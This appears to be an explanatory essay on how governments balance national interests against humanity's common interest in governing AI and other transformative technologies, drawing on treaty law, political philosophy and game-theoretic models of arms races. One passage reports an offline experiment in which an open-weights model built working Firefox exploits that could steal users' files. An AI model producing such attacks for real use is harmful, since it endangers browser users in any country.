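# Balancing national interests against the common interest of humanity in governing transformative technologies

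## National interest and the common interest of humanity

A state's national interest is what serves its own people and institutions, while the common interest of humanity is what serves people everywhere. The two often coincide, but a government that regulates a powerful technology sometimes has to choose between them, because it answers to its own citizens while the technology affects everyone. Governments faced this choice over atomic energy in 1946, ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1980s, and vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they face it now over artificial intelligence (AI).

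### Transformative technologies

A transformative technology is one that can change economic, military or political life on the scale of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) argue that such changes are all practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo them, however motivated. The changes differ in breadth and extremity. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war between great powers but had little effect on most of economic life, while electricity affected almost every part of life. The paper counts only the agricultural and industrial revolutions as extreme enough to have changed long-run measures of human wealth and well-being.

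Irreversibility matters most for governments. An ordinary regulatory mistake does harm until a later government repeals it, but a mistake in governing a transformative technology may have irreversible consequences for people who had no say in it, including foreigners and people not yet born.

Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms to release energy, is the best-documented case. It shows the political difficulty in a simple form because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. AI is the main present case and a broader one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that systems that already existed could transform surveillance or warfare, and that systems able to do most economically useful work could have effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. Two other technologies raise the same problem. Engineered biology, the deliberate redesign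 of organisms, could yield new medicines or new epidemics. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, and one country's attempt would alter the weather in all the others.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. American and Chinese developers lead the field in late 2026, with the Americans ahead. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. Progress is fast. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier. The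 brief also reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

How far China trails is less certain. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar lag when it tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model performed about as well overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, however, concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has closed almost completely. Both can be true, since a small gap in test scores may still take months to close.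 But because the Stanford chapter describes 2025 and warns that the tests are becoming less reliable, a lag of around half a year seems the safer estimate.

### Harm that crosses borders

Cross-border harm is damage that an activity in one country does to people in another. Fallout, pathogens, greenhouse gases and software can all cause it. Z.ai publishes its GLM models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3, a later model in the series, used security fixes that had not yet reached users of the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six recent versions, at about $1,000 each. The attacks could steal files from a Firefox user who opened a malicious web page. The researchers ran the test offline and harmed nobody, but in a real attack the user and the attacker could each be in any country.

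Harm that falls abroad can lead a government to approve projects that do more harm than good, even when nobody means ill. Suppose a project brings a country benefits worth 10 and does damage worth 15, all of it abroad. A government that counts only domestic effects will approve it, though the world as a whole ends up 5 worse off. National politics does not ordinarily correct this, because the people harmed do not vote in that country. Philosophers disagree about how much the government morally owes them.

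### Sovereignty and consent

A legislature can forbid or tax a project within its own country, but there is no world government that could impose a rule on all states. Each state is sovereign, which means that it holds the final legal authority over its own territory and recognises no superior.

States instead have treaties, which work by consent. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the rules for treaties, defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty in force for it, and a third state as one that is not a party. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without its consent (United Nations, 1980). Article 35 adds that a third state must accept any duty expressly and in writing. If ninety countries signed a treaty limiting the training of dangerous AI systems, a country that stayed out could therefore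 train them without breaching it.

International law rests mostly on consent, but long-standing custom can bind states that never signed a treaty, and the UN Security Council can give orders to every member. Members accepted that power when they joined, however, and any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a substantive resolution. The Council is therefore least able to constrain the countries that lead in AI.

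This helps to explain why the idea of a single world body to govern AI lost support so quickly. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Less than a year later Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, judged that the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies with different members and tasks, partly because the major powers and the leading companies were competing for the technology's rewards. A patchwork is easier to build than a single institution but, as they acknowledge, it lets a dissatisfied government choose the forum that suits it or set up a rival one.

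### What a national interest consists of

Since states must consent, much depends on what they think their interests are. A national interest has four main parts. Security is protection from attack and coercion. Wealth covers incomes, industries and tax revenue. Freedom of action is the ability to decide without asking another state's permission. Standing is other governments' regard for a country, which the country can often turn into influence.

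These parts conflict with one another even when foreigners' interests are left aside. A country that admits nuclear inspectors gives up some freedom of action but may gain security if its neighbours admit them too. Selling advanced chips to a rival makes a country wealthier but may make it less secure. So people who call a policy "in the national interest" are usually making an unstated judgement about which part should prevail, and sometimes they are presenting a single industry's interest as the nation's. A government can be wrong about the national interest, just as a person can be wrong about what is good for them.

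A further complication is how states measure success. An absolute gain improves a country's position compared with its own past, while a relative gain improves its position compared with a rival's. For example, countries A and B might have economic and military strength of 100 and 80. One possible agreement would add 5 to A and 10 to B, and another would add 3 to A and 1 to B. The first gives A the larger absolute gain but narrows its lead from 20 to 15, while the second widens its lead to 22.

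| | Strength of A | Strength of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Agreement that adds 5 and 10 | 105 | 90 | 15 |
| Agreement that adds 3 and 1 | 103 | 81 | 22 |

If country A cares about absolute gains, it will sign the richer agreement. If it cares about its lead over the other country, it will prefer the poorer agreement, and it would choose no agreement over the richer one, even though both countries would then be worse off than they could be.

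Political scientists have long disagreed about whether states normally focus on relative or absolute gains. Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for security, tend to stress relative gains, while those with more faith in institutions stress absolute gains. In 1991, Robert Powell used a simple game-theoretic model to explain the difference by the constraints states face, without assuming that they want different things. A government has reason to watch the gap if a rival could use its extra strength to attack without heavy losses, but if the losses would be too great for war to be a realistic option, it can accept its own gain and ignore the rival's. The Open University's *China and the USA* similarly says that even many realists accept that relative gains matter greatly only against a powerful and hostile rival.

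The number of countries also matters. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* argues that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but does so much less among many. To see why, suppose the figures above included a third country, C, at 90, that would accept the richer agreement with B if A refused it. After A's refusal, B would still rise to 90 and C would rise to 95, while A stayed at 100. A would then lead B by 10 and C by 5, whereas signing would have given it a lead of 15 over each.

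By this reasoning, AI is a hard case for international agreement. Many countries use it, but two dominate its development, and they regard each other as military rivals. Concern about relative gains obstructs agreement most under these conditions.

### Three senses of the common interest

"The common interest of humanity" is even vaguer than "the national interest", and people who use the phrase may mean any of three things.

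The *shared* interest is what every state wants. This definition suits a world of sovereign states, because states can all sign an agreement to pursue what they already want. But a single unwilling government can defeat a claim of shared interest, and the definition leaves out people whose government ignores them. It also has to be applied carefully, because a state can want something in one capacity and resist it in another. A coal exporter has an interest in a stable climate as one country among many, and an opposite interest as a seller of coal.

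The *summed* interest adds up the gains and losses of all living people, regardless of nationality. It gives no government a veto, but it allows a large benefit to some to outweigh a real loss to others. This also happens in domestic politics. The New Zealand Public Service Commission's *Pursuing the public interest* observes that treating the public interest as a sum or average of private interests leaves winners and losers, or a compromise somewhere in between. Somebody also has to do the adding, even though people's gains come in different forms.

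The *long-run* interest includes future people as well as living ones. If humanity survives for long, future people will greatly outnumber the living, so this version of the common interest gives enormous weight to extinction and irreversible change. But future people cannot vote, bargain or correct anyone who speaks for them, and predictions about their welfare are unreliable. A government can therefore defend almost any present sacrifice by claiming that it will benefit people in the distant future.

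National interest, the interests of people alive today and the interests of future generations would all favor deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth. A commentary in Resources, written just after the Bali climate conference of December 2007, imagines astronomers discovering that a massive asteroid will strike in 25 years and almost certainly end the human species. The stakes are so high that a single country would gain from deflecting it even if it paid for the whole mission. The Institute of International Relations Prague expects governments sooner or later to regard deflection systems as having military as well as civilian uses, so states that agree on deflecting the asteroid may still disagree about who should hold the equipment.

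A patent lets its owner stop others from making an invention for a limited period. Waiving the patents on a vaccine during a pandemic would let any capable factory copy it. No shared interest supports a waiver, because the patent-holders' home countries expect to lose by it. When India and South Africa proposed one for Covid-19 products in October 2020, Switzerland, Britain and the European Union were among the opponents. The summed interest probably favours a waiver if it leads to many more doses, since lives saved in poor countries would count for far more than lost profits. But where factories lack ingredients or know-how, removing the patent alone yields few extra doses. The long-run interest could go either way. If companies come to expect waivers, they may invest less in the vaccine for the next pandemic, though governments could make up the shortfall if they committed public money.

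The last case is one country keeping a large lead in AI. This serves every part of the leader's national interest, at least at first. It cannot be a shared interest, because the leader's rivals do not want it and some of its friends may not either. Whether it serves the sum of living people depends on what the leader does with its position. Most people alive might benefit if it sold access cheaply and spread new medicines quickly, but not if it kept the gains at home or used them to coerce others. For future people, the stakes are higher and the answer is less certain. A secure leader might have time to make its systems safe before building stronger ones. It might also acquire power that no later generation could take back, which is the most worrying form of practical irreversibility.

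Because the senses of the common interest conflict, a government that defends a patent or a lead in AI can claim to serve humanity by appealing to future people, while its critics appeal to people living now, and both sides may be sincere. Facts about factories and research budgets could settle much of the argument over vaccines, but less of the argument over AI, which depends heavily on trust in one government.

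### Global public goods and free riding

People can agree that something is good without anybody paying for it. Economists call a benefit a public good if it is nonrival and nonexcludable. Whiteside (2009), in a review of Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, illustrates both properties with a lighthouse. Its light is nonrival because one ship's use leaves as much for the next, and nonexcludable because the keeper cannot hide it from ships that have not paid. A global public good has both properties worldwide. The eradication of smallpox is the standard example of success. When the campaign began, the disease killed over a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries gained as well, according to the commentary in Resources, since they could stop using a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine.

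Nonexcludability encourages free riding, which means enjoying a shared good while others pay for it. Suppose ten equal countries can each spend 4 on cutting emissions, and each country's cuts bring a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten pay, each receives 10 for its 4, a net gain of 6. But a country that doesn't pay while the other nine do receives 9 for nothing, and a country that pays alone loses 3. Each country therefore does better by not paying, whatever the others do, but if none of them pays, they all miss out on a benefit they wanted. Within a country, the government solves this problem by taxing everyone. The asteroid case avoids the problem because a single payer's benefit exceeds the entire cost. Economists classify public goods partly by how much joint effort they need.

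Transformative technologies provide some public goods and many goods that are not public. A published method for making AI systems safer is a public good, because any laboratory can use it without depriving another. Lower risk of a global catastrophe is another, and AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* lists reducing existential risk, the danger of human extinction or permanent collapse, among the goods that the world supplies only in part or not at all. Access to a frontier model is not a public good, because the model's owner can cut off a customer's access. A patented vaccine is not one either, because the law lets the patent owner exclude others from using the formula, even though everyone could use it at once. Such goods reach other countries only if their owners sell or share them, or if a rule obliges them to. A few treaties set such a rule, most famously for the deep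 seabed as the common heritage of mankind.

When a good does require joint effort, states have to exchange promises, and a country that expects others to break theirs will not contribute. Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or records, that a state keeps its promises. It is much harder for some technologies than for others. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its containers, but the owner of an AI model can copy it in minutes and leave the original in place.

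## How far a government may favour its own people

Most people expect their government to care more about them than about foreigners. A common argument for this treats the government as an agent, someone who acts on behalf of another person (the principal), as a lawyer acts for a client:

1. A government acts for its citizens.
2. An agent should advance its principal's interests.
3. Therefore a government should put its citizens' interests first.

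The conclusion that citizens come first leaves open how much priority they get. It might mean only that a government should favour them when competing claims are otherwise equal, or that one citizen's life counts as much as ten foreign lives, or that foreigners count for nothing. Choosing among these requires knowing why a government acts for its citizens at all and what acting on someone's behalf permits.

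### Why a government acts for its citizens

One possible reason for a government to favour its own citizens is that a country resembles a club whose members make sacrifices for one another and share the proceeds. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, tested this idea against how countries actually treat people. Guest workers may contribute to a society for decades without becoming members. A citizen born with a severe disability may never contribute as much as they receive, yet remains a full member, and most people think that is right. Mutual benefit therefore cannot be what gives citizens their claim to favoured treatment.

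Goodin himself holds that duties to compatriots are shares of general duties that everyone owes to everyone. If a hundred people on a beach all swim out to rescue one drowning swimmer, they will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard, whose special duty to the swimmer derives from everyone's general duty to help. Hospital patients likewise do better with one doctor each than with a small fraction of every doctor's time. On this view, borders similarly match each person with a state that is responsible for them.

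On Goodin's account, states may press their own citizens' claims hard only if everyone else has a competent advocate too. If a hospital admits a patient and forgets to assign a doctor, every doctor there becomes responsible, and Goodin thinks states are jointly responsible for refugees in the same way. He thought the real world was so far from meeting the condition that giving priority to compatriots was often, and perhaps ordinarily, wrong. AI makes the condition harder to meet. The government of Malawi can speak for Malawians in many disputes, but it has almost no influence over whether a laboratory in California trains a dangerous system.

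Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, allows even less partiality. Singer's test is whether an impartial observer would approve of people having the special duty. Parents' preference for their own children passes, partly because suppressing it does more harm than good. In the early days of Israel's kibbutzim, some of the more radical ones raised children collectively, and mothers would sneak into the nursery at night to hold their own. Friendship also passes, but preference for compatriots barely does. Singer accepts that it is often efficient for each state to look after its own people, but points out that $1,000 would barely support a family for a month in a rich country and was three times the average annual income in some poor ones, which makes efficiency a reason to send the money abroad.

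The strongest defence of national ties rests on their value in themselves rather than on efficiency. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, argues that special duties arise within groups that are valuable in themselves and do not rest on injustice, provided the duties are part of what holds the group together. Friendship is the easiest example, since people who felt no special duty to each other would hardly be friends. Miller thinks nations qualify because a shared national identity has value in itself and supports collective projects such as democracy and social justice. In an earlier book, Miller also argued that morality must fit people's natural sentiments. Singer replies that most people, outside wartime, feel little natural affection for compatriots they have never met, so an appeal to sentiment would excuse them from helping those compatriots too.

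Miller's account, unlike Goodin's, recognises that people accept taxes and conscription partly because they feel that they belong together. An administrative division of labour would not give them that feeling. But Miller also holds that partiality is limited by human rights and fair dealing, including a duty not to harm foreigners. *Reasonable impartiality and priority for compatriots*, a critique of this kind of liberal nationalism, objects that its defenders tend to forget debts that cross borders, such as those from contracts and past wrongs, and duties that nobody has assigned to any state.

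### What an agent may not do

The second premise needs a qualification. A lawyer should advance a client's interests but may not bribe a juror, because the client has no right to bribe jurors and so cannot give the lawyer that right. Similarly, citizens cannot authorise their government to do to foreigners what they could not rightly do themselves.

Pogge (1996), in *The bounds of nationalism*, distinguishes two kinds of national priority and argues that both are limited in scope. Common nationalism is greater concern for the flourishing of one's own state and compatriots, and lofty nationalism is greater concern for the justice of one's own state and the wrongs its members suffer. Pogge's later work on poverty starts from a widely held view that the duty not to harm comes first, and that duties to help are strongest towards family and weakest towards unrelated foreigners. On this view, a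 government may build hospitals at home before it builds any abroad, but it may not dump their waste in a neighbouring country.

Some rules of international law protect foreigners better than a state's own citizens. As Goodin points out, a state may let factory fumes damage its own citizens' property but not property across the border. American law at the time capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million. Goodin argues that if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had suffered a partial meltdown and polluted Canada, the cap would not have limited what Canadians could recover under international law. The difference makes sense, since Americans shared in the benefits of nuclear power and could vote for a different cap.

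It is sometimes hard to say what counts as harm. Pogge holds that the global economic order harms people in developing countries, but Mathias Risse replies that the same order is plausibly responsible for much of the improvement in human well-being over the past 200 years. They disagree partly because Pogge compares the present with a fairer order, while Risse compares it with the past. AI will raise similar disputes, for example if American software puts Filipino call-centre workers out of a job. A project that might kill foreigners is a much clearer case, because death would leave them worse off on either comparison.

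### Sovereigns as trustees of humanity

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti (2013, in *AJIL Symposium*) challenges the first premise by denying that a government acts for its citizens alone. He argues that sovereigns are also trustees of humanity, with duties to everyone their policies affect. One reason is self-determination, since people cannot run their own lives if foreign governments shape those lives without listening to them. Another is that a government which recognises the equal worth of all people must justify treating foreigners differently. He also argues that the earth belongs to everyone, so a state owes others an explanation for keeping part of it to itself.

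On this view, a government has modest duties to foreigners. It must weigh their interests, give those affected a voice, and accommodate them when this requires no sacrifice and, in a catastrophe, even when it requires some. It may still give priority to its citizens. An American regulator deciding whether to license a frontier model would have to hear objections from Kenya but could overrule them for a good reason.

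An obvious objection is that nobody appointed these trustees. In an ordinary trust, someone hands over property on stated terms, and a court can remove a trustee who breaks them. Colonial powers also claimed to hold conquered peoples in trust, and used the claim to justify exploiting them. Benvenisti replies that his version of trusteeship restricts powerful states and does not license them to intervene, because it gives foreigners a voice in their decisions. That answers the colonial worry. The lack of appointment counts more against the title of trustee than against the duties, since power over others can create duties without appointment. Drivers, for example, must take care around pedestrians who never chose them, though nobody would call a driver the pedestrians' trustee.

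Enforcement is a bigger problem. The International Court of Justice called present generations "trustees of humanity" in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, and in *Trustees of Humanity* (2026), Benvenisti reads the opinion as support for the theory. But the phrase came in a passage on fairness between generations. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the Court used that principle to interpret existing rules and not as a separate source of obligations. The Court did recognise a customary duty, owed to all states, to prevent significant harm to the climate system, according to UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States*. However, Policy Center for the New South's *Law as Provocation* (2026) argues that the opinion cannot compel states to comply. For now, enforcing a duty to foreigners depends mostly on a state's own courts and legislature, which answer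 to its citizens.

### The common good principle

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, proposed the common good principle, under which nobody should build superintelligence except to benefit everyone and to serve moral ideals that people broadly agree on. Part of the case for it is fairness. The project endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it, so everyone should get a share of the gains. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give the example of a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk. They suggest that policymakers consider compensating people for the risk itself, since those who die cannot be compensated afterwards. Compensation is better than nothing, but developers would still need the consent of the people they put at risk.

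A laboratory could meet much of the principle by adopting what Bostrom calls a windfall clause, under which its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and the rest would go to humanity as a whole. Bostrom suggested that states could likewise agree to share out evenly any part of a country's GDP above, say, 90% of the world's, though a country with 89% would then owe nothing. If world output reached $1,000 trillion and a country of 340 million people produced 95% of it, that country would give up $50 trillion, or about $6,100 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. This would almost double output per head in the rest of the world and leave the leading country with more than $2.6 million per citizen.

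Money is also the smaller part of a state's obligations under the principle. A government can inspect a laboratory and enforce its promises, but no higher authority can do the same to a state, which can license the laboratory's project, seize it or turn it into a weapon. A state would breach the principle by building superintelligence to dominate other countries, even if it later shared the income, or by accepting extra danger for everyone to protect its lead. It can still profit, as a firm can, but it has to take foreigners into account when it decides how much risk to allow.

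Bostrom wanted people to adopt the norm early, while nobody knew who would build superintelligence first. A participant in *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group on his book, objected that everyone would support the norm beforehand but that any party with an advantage was unlikely to share it. The objection is stronger now because two countries know they dominate the field.

### A 1% chance of killing everyone

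Suppose a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, is considering a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone on earth. The expected number of deaths is 3.4 million if its government counts only citizens (1% of 340 million), and 82 million if it counts all 8.2 billion people.

Now suppose that all the gains go to the country's citizens and are measured in lives saved, for example by new medicines. Both governments should reject the project if the expected gain is below 3.4 million lives and accept it if the gain is above 82 million. Between those figures, only the first government should accept it.

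The gains can also be in money. American regulators value preventing one expected death at roughly $10 million, though they developed such figures for much smaller risks. At that rate a government that counts only citizens needs a gain of $34 trillion, around a year of American output. A government that counts everyone equally needs $820 trillion, about ten times the world's output in 2017. Governments can also choose a weight in between:

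| Weight of a foreign life relative to a citizen's | Weighted expected deaths | National gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 million | $34 trillion |
| One tenth | 11.3 million | $113 trillion |
| One half | 42.7 million | $427 trillion |
| Equal | 82 million | $820 trillion |

Because foreigners outnumber citizens by 23 to 1, giving their interests even a small weight makes a large difference. Counting a foreigner's interests at one twentieth of a citizen's more than doubles the gain needed.

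The threshold in the first row is high too. A project that would add $5 trillion to national income falls short of it, even with foreigners counting for nothing. A government that believed the risk was 1% and cared only about its own people should therefore refuse most such projects, unless it thought a rival would run the same risk anyway. When the risk is smaller, giving weight to foreigners changes the decision on more projects. At 0.01%, the two thresholds fall to $340 billion and $8.2 trillion, and the gains from a successful AI industry could easily lie between them.

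The two governments disagree only because the gains go solely to one country's citizens. If the medicines saved 2% of people everywhere, the expected gain would be 6.8 million lives counting only citizens, or 164 million counting everyone, and both governments would accept. Bostrom and colleagues note that superintelligence might remove the limits that ageing places on human lifespans. About 3 million Americans and 60 million people worldwide die each year, so both governments could accept a project that prevented most deaths everywhere two years sooner, despite the 1% risk.

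Miller and Pogge would object to using the lower weights here. Both allow a government to favour citizens when it gives help, but this project imposes a risk of death, and the duty not to harm covers foreigners too. On their views, the risk to foreigners should count in full, and perhaps no gain to citizens could justify it. An absolute ban on endangering strangers would go too far, since it would also rule out aviation and power stations. But those activities expose far fewer people to much smaller risks, and many of those people also benefit from them.

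Counting future citizens raises the national figure sharply. A stable population of 340 million people who each live 80 years has 4.25 million births a year, or 4.25 billion over the next thousand years. A 1% chance of preventing all those births adds 42.5 million lives to the expected loss, bringing the national total to about 46 million. A one-off gain worth $100 trillion to living citizens would pass the original national test but fail this one, though a permanent gain might still pass because future citizens would benefit too. If future citizens are counted over about 1,850 years, the country's expected loss reaches 82 million, the same as the figure for everyone alive today.

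Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create a person is a loss comparable to a death, and a government that thinks it is not can leave these figures out. International law does little to settle the matter. Lalonde (2026) finds in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change* that the Court's opinion leaves key gaps on justice between generations. Over a thousand years, the distinction between citizens and foreigners also becomes less clear, because people migrate and marry across borders. Many of the distant descendants of today's Americans will be citizens of other countries, and many future Americans will descend from people who are foreigners now.

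## When self-interest produces the shared good and when it does not

A government that cares only about its own citizens can still have good reason to protect everyone, because a global catastrophe would kill its own people too. But it also has to consider what its rivals will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when these motives lead states to cooperate and when they lead to a race that every participant would rather avoid.

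### Two states that race or hold back

Suppose two states can each race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 40 from slower, safer progress. If only one races, its lead is worth 100, but racing creates a chance p of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 1,000, so its expected payoff is 100 − 1,000p. The other state faces the same danger and loses another 30 by falling behind, so its expected payoff is −30 − 1,000p. If both race, neither gets a clear lead and each gets 50, but their haste raises the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, so each state's expected payoff is 50 − 1,000(p + 0.03), or 20 − 1,000p.

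| A state's choice | Its rival's choice | The state's payoff | If p is 2% | If p is 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Race | Hold back | 100 − 1,000p | 80 | 30 |
| Hold back | Race | −30 − 1,000p | −50 | −100 |
| Race | Race | 20 − 1,000p | 0 | −50 |

When p is 2%, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 80 rather than 40 if the rival holds back, and 0 rather than −50 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 0, although they would have got 40 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by making a certain choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off when they both make it than when neither does. Trust doesn't help, because a state would still race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

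When p is 7%, a state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, since it gets 40 that way and only 30 by racing alone. But if it expects its rival to race, it should race too, since it gets −50 rather than −100. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Neither state wants to race if the other holds back, but each is afraid of being the only one to hold back.

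The change comes at 6%, where the lone racer's payoff of 100 − 1,000p equals 40. There is no such threshold when the rival is already racing, because the state faces the danger p either way. Joining in gives it 50 instead of a loss of 30, an improvement of 80, while the extra three percentage points of risk reduce its payoff by only 30. So in this model even a very dangerous race can continue once it has started.

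A stag hunt requires less trust when the danger is greater. If q is the chance that the rival holds back and p is 7%, holding back yields 40q − 100(1 − q) on average and racing yields 30q − 50(1 − q), so a state should hold back only if q is above 83%. This threshold falls to 56% when p is 10%, and to 26% when p is 20%.

Real governments do not know p, and they may estimate it differently. If state A thinks the risk is 2% and state B thinks it is 7%, A will race whatever B does. B will race too if it knows what A thinks, although by its own estimate this creates a 10% chance of catastrophe. Both will also race if each privately believes 7% but thinks the other believes 2%. A state therefore needs to know that its rival takes the danger seriously. The rival's word is weak evidence, because every state gains when others hold back and so has a motive to exaggerate. Research that scientists in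 both countries can check would be more convincing.

The loss of 1,000 is also open to dispute, since a government that gave weight to foreigners' lives would put it higher. If the loss is 3,000 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold falls from 6% to 2%. A state then does better by holding back even if its rival races, because joining the race would still gain it 80 but would now add 90 in expected loss. The weight that two states give to foreigners' lives can therefore determine which game they are playing.

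### Five types of global public good

Restraint in a race is one of several kinds of global public good. The economist Scott Barrett sorts these goods into five types by whose effort determines how much the world gets. AI Impacts (2016) lists the same types, and the established examples below come from its list.

| Type | Supply depends on | Established example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
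| Single best effort | The one best effort | Asteroid defence | A breakthrough in proving that a system is safe |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication | Keeping thieves from copying dangerous models |
| Aggregate effort | Everyone's total effort | Climate change mitigation | Repairing software flaws that AI could exploit |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Not training systems beyond an agreed level |
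| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | A common format for reporting AI accidents |

Self-interest comes closest to supplying a good on its own when one country's effort is enough. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a good to be willing to pay its whole cost. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives polio vaccines as an example. An American charity paid for the research, the benefit to the United States alone exceeded the cost, and the rest of the world also got the vaccines' formulas. But a privileged group helps others only with problems that its richest members share. Barrett cites a finding that in 2000 only 10% of the world's research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that fell on the poorest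 people. An American laboratory likewise has more reason to fix an AI model's dangerous errors in English than in Swahili.

A country that pays alone will usually stop too early. Suppose the United States can fund two safety projects that cost 4 each. The first would bring 10 to the United States and 30 to other countries, and the second would bring 3 and 9. The United States will fund only the first, though the second would bring the world 12 for a cost of 4. Governments may also delay in the hope that someone else will pay, as Jonathan Anomaly notes in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The eradication of smallpox saved the United States about $150 million a year, more than the $98 million total of international assistance to the campaign. According to Barrett, voluntary contributions were nevertheless miserly, and the campaign nearly failed.

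Smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. The last country with the disease has a strong motive to eradicate it, since it can then stop vaccinating, but it may lack the means. Rich countries can often solve such problems by paying for the poorest ones. Helping other countries guard their AI models against theft would follow the same logic, at least where they lack money or skill. Such help would not work on a government that wanted the models to spread.

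With aggregate efforts, such as cutting emissions, each country has reason to do whatever benefits it on balance and little reason to do more. Its efforts can lead others to do less, for instance when factories move to countries with weaker rules. Coordination is far easier. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929, without being forced, to reduce accidents with traffic from Spain. Countries would have to negotiate a common format for reporting accidents involving transformative technologies, but once most of them used it, the rest would gain by joining. The main danger is that they settle on a poor standard and then find it hard to change.

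Mutual restraint is harder because it often takes the form of a prisoner's dilemma. It also requires states to agree that the forbidden thing is bad. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating a ban on human genetic enhancement as a global public good, since many people may have no opinion on it and better technology may answer the objections. Anomaly distinguishes outcomes that people collectively desire from outcomes that are desirable according to some moral theory. The same objection applies to a limit on AI training, which is a shared good only among states that think the danger outweighs the benefits and is a loss for any other state.

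### How concern for relative gains narrows agreement

The two states in the model care only about their own payoffs. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that scholars who trusted international institutions had misunderstood why states hesitate to cooperate. In his account, a state fears both that its partner will cheat and that a partner who keeps every promise will gain more than it does. He expressed a state's satisfaction as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them.

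Suppose an agreement produces gains of 10 for two states to divide. If k is 0, each will accept any share above zero. If k is 1, a state needs at least 3.3, because with anything less the gap between the two states' gains would outweigh its own gain. If k is 2, it needs at least 4. The range of divisions acceptable to both is 10/(1 + 2k) wide, so it shrinks from 10 to 3.3 and then to 2. An equal split is always acceptable, and if a deal is lopsided, the state that gains more can make joining worthwhile for the other with a side payment of money, technology or access. But both states have to know roughly who will gain what. Nobody can predict this with much confidence for an agreement on AI, where a limit on chips might favour whichever country had the better algorithms.

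The same concern makes racing more tempting. In the two-state model, a lone racer finishes 130 ahead of its rival. If k is only 0.1, that gap adds 13 to the racer's satisfaction and raises the threshold from 6% to 7.3%, so the game at 7% changes from a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. If k is 0.5, the threshold is 12.5%.

Snidal replied to such arguments in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concerns about relative gains impede cooperation less as the number of states grows. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, contends that this conclusion depends on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. The dispute matters little for frontier AI because two rivals dominate the field.

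### The commitment problem

Two states may both prefer a deal to a race and still fail to reach a deal, because both know that one of them will later be able to break its promise. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. It is worst when states meet only once. Barrett (1999) observes that the collective good is lost in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with no central authority.

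Repeated dealings can help. Suppose that p is 2%, the two states face the same choice every year, and each holds back until the other races, then races every year after that. Holding back is worth 40 a year, while cheating is worth 80 in the first year and nothing after that. The states can then sustain restraint if their relationship has at least a 50% chance each year of lasting another year. If cheating could go unnoticed for two years, that chance would have to be at least about 71%. Verification is valuable partly because it helps states detect cheating sooner.

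But the victim of cheating must be able to respond. If a year of secret racing gave the cheater a permanent lead, the threat to race in later years would not deter cheating. Many people expect superintelligence to give its owner such a lead. If they are right, methods that worked for slower arms races may fail.

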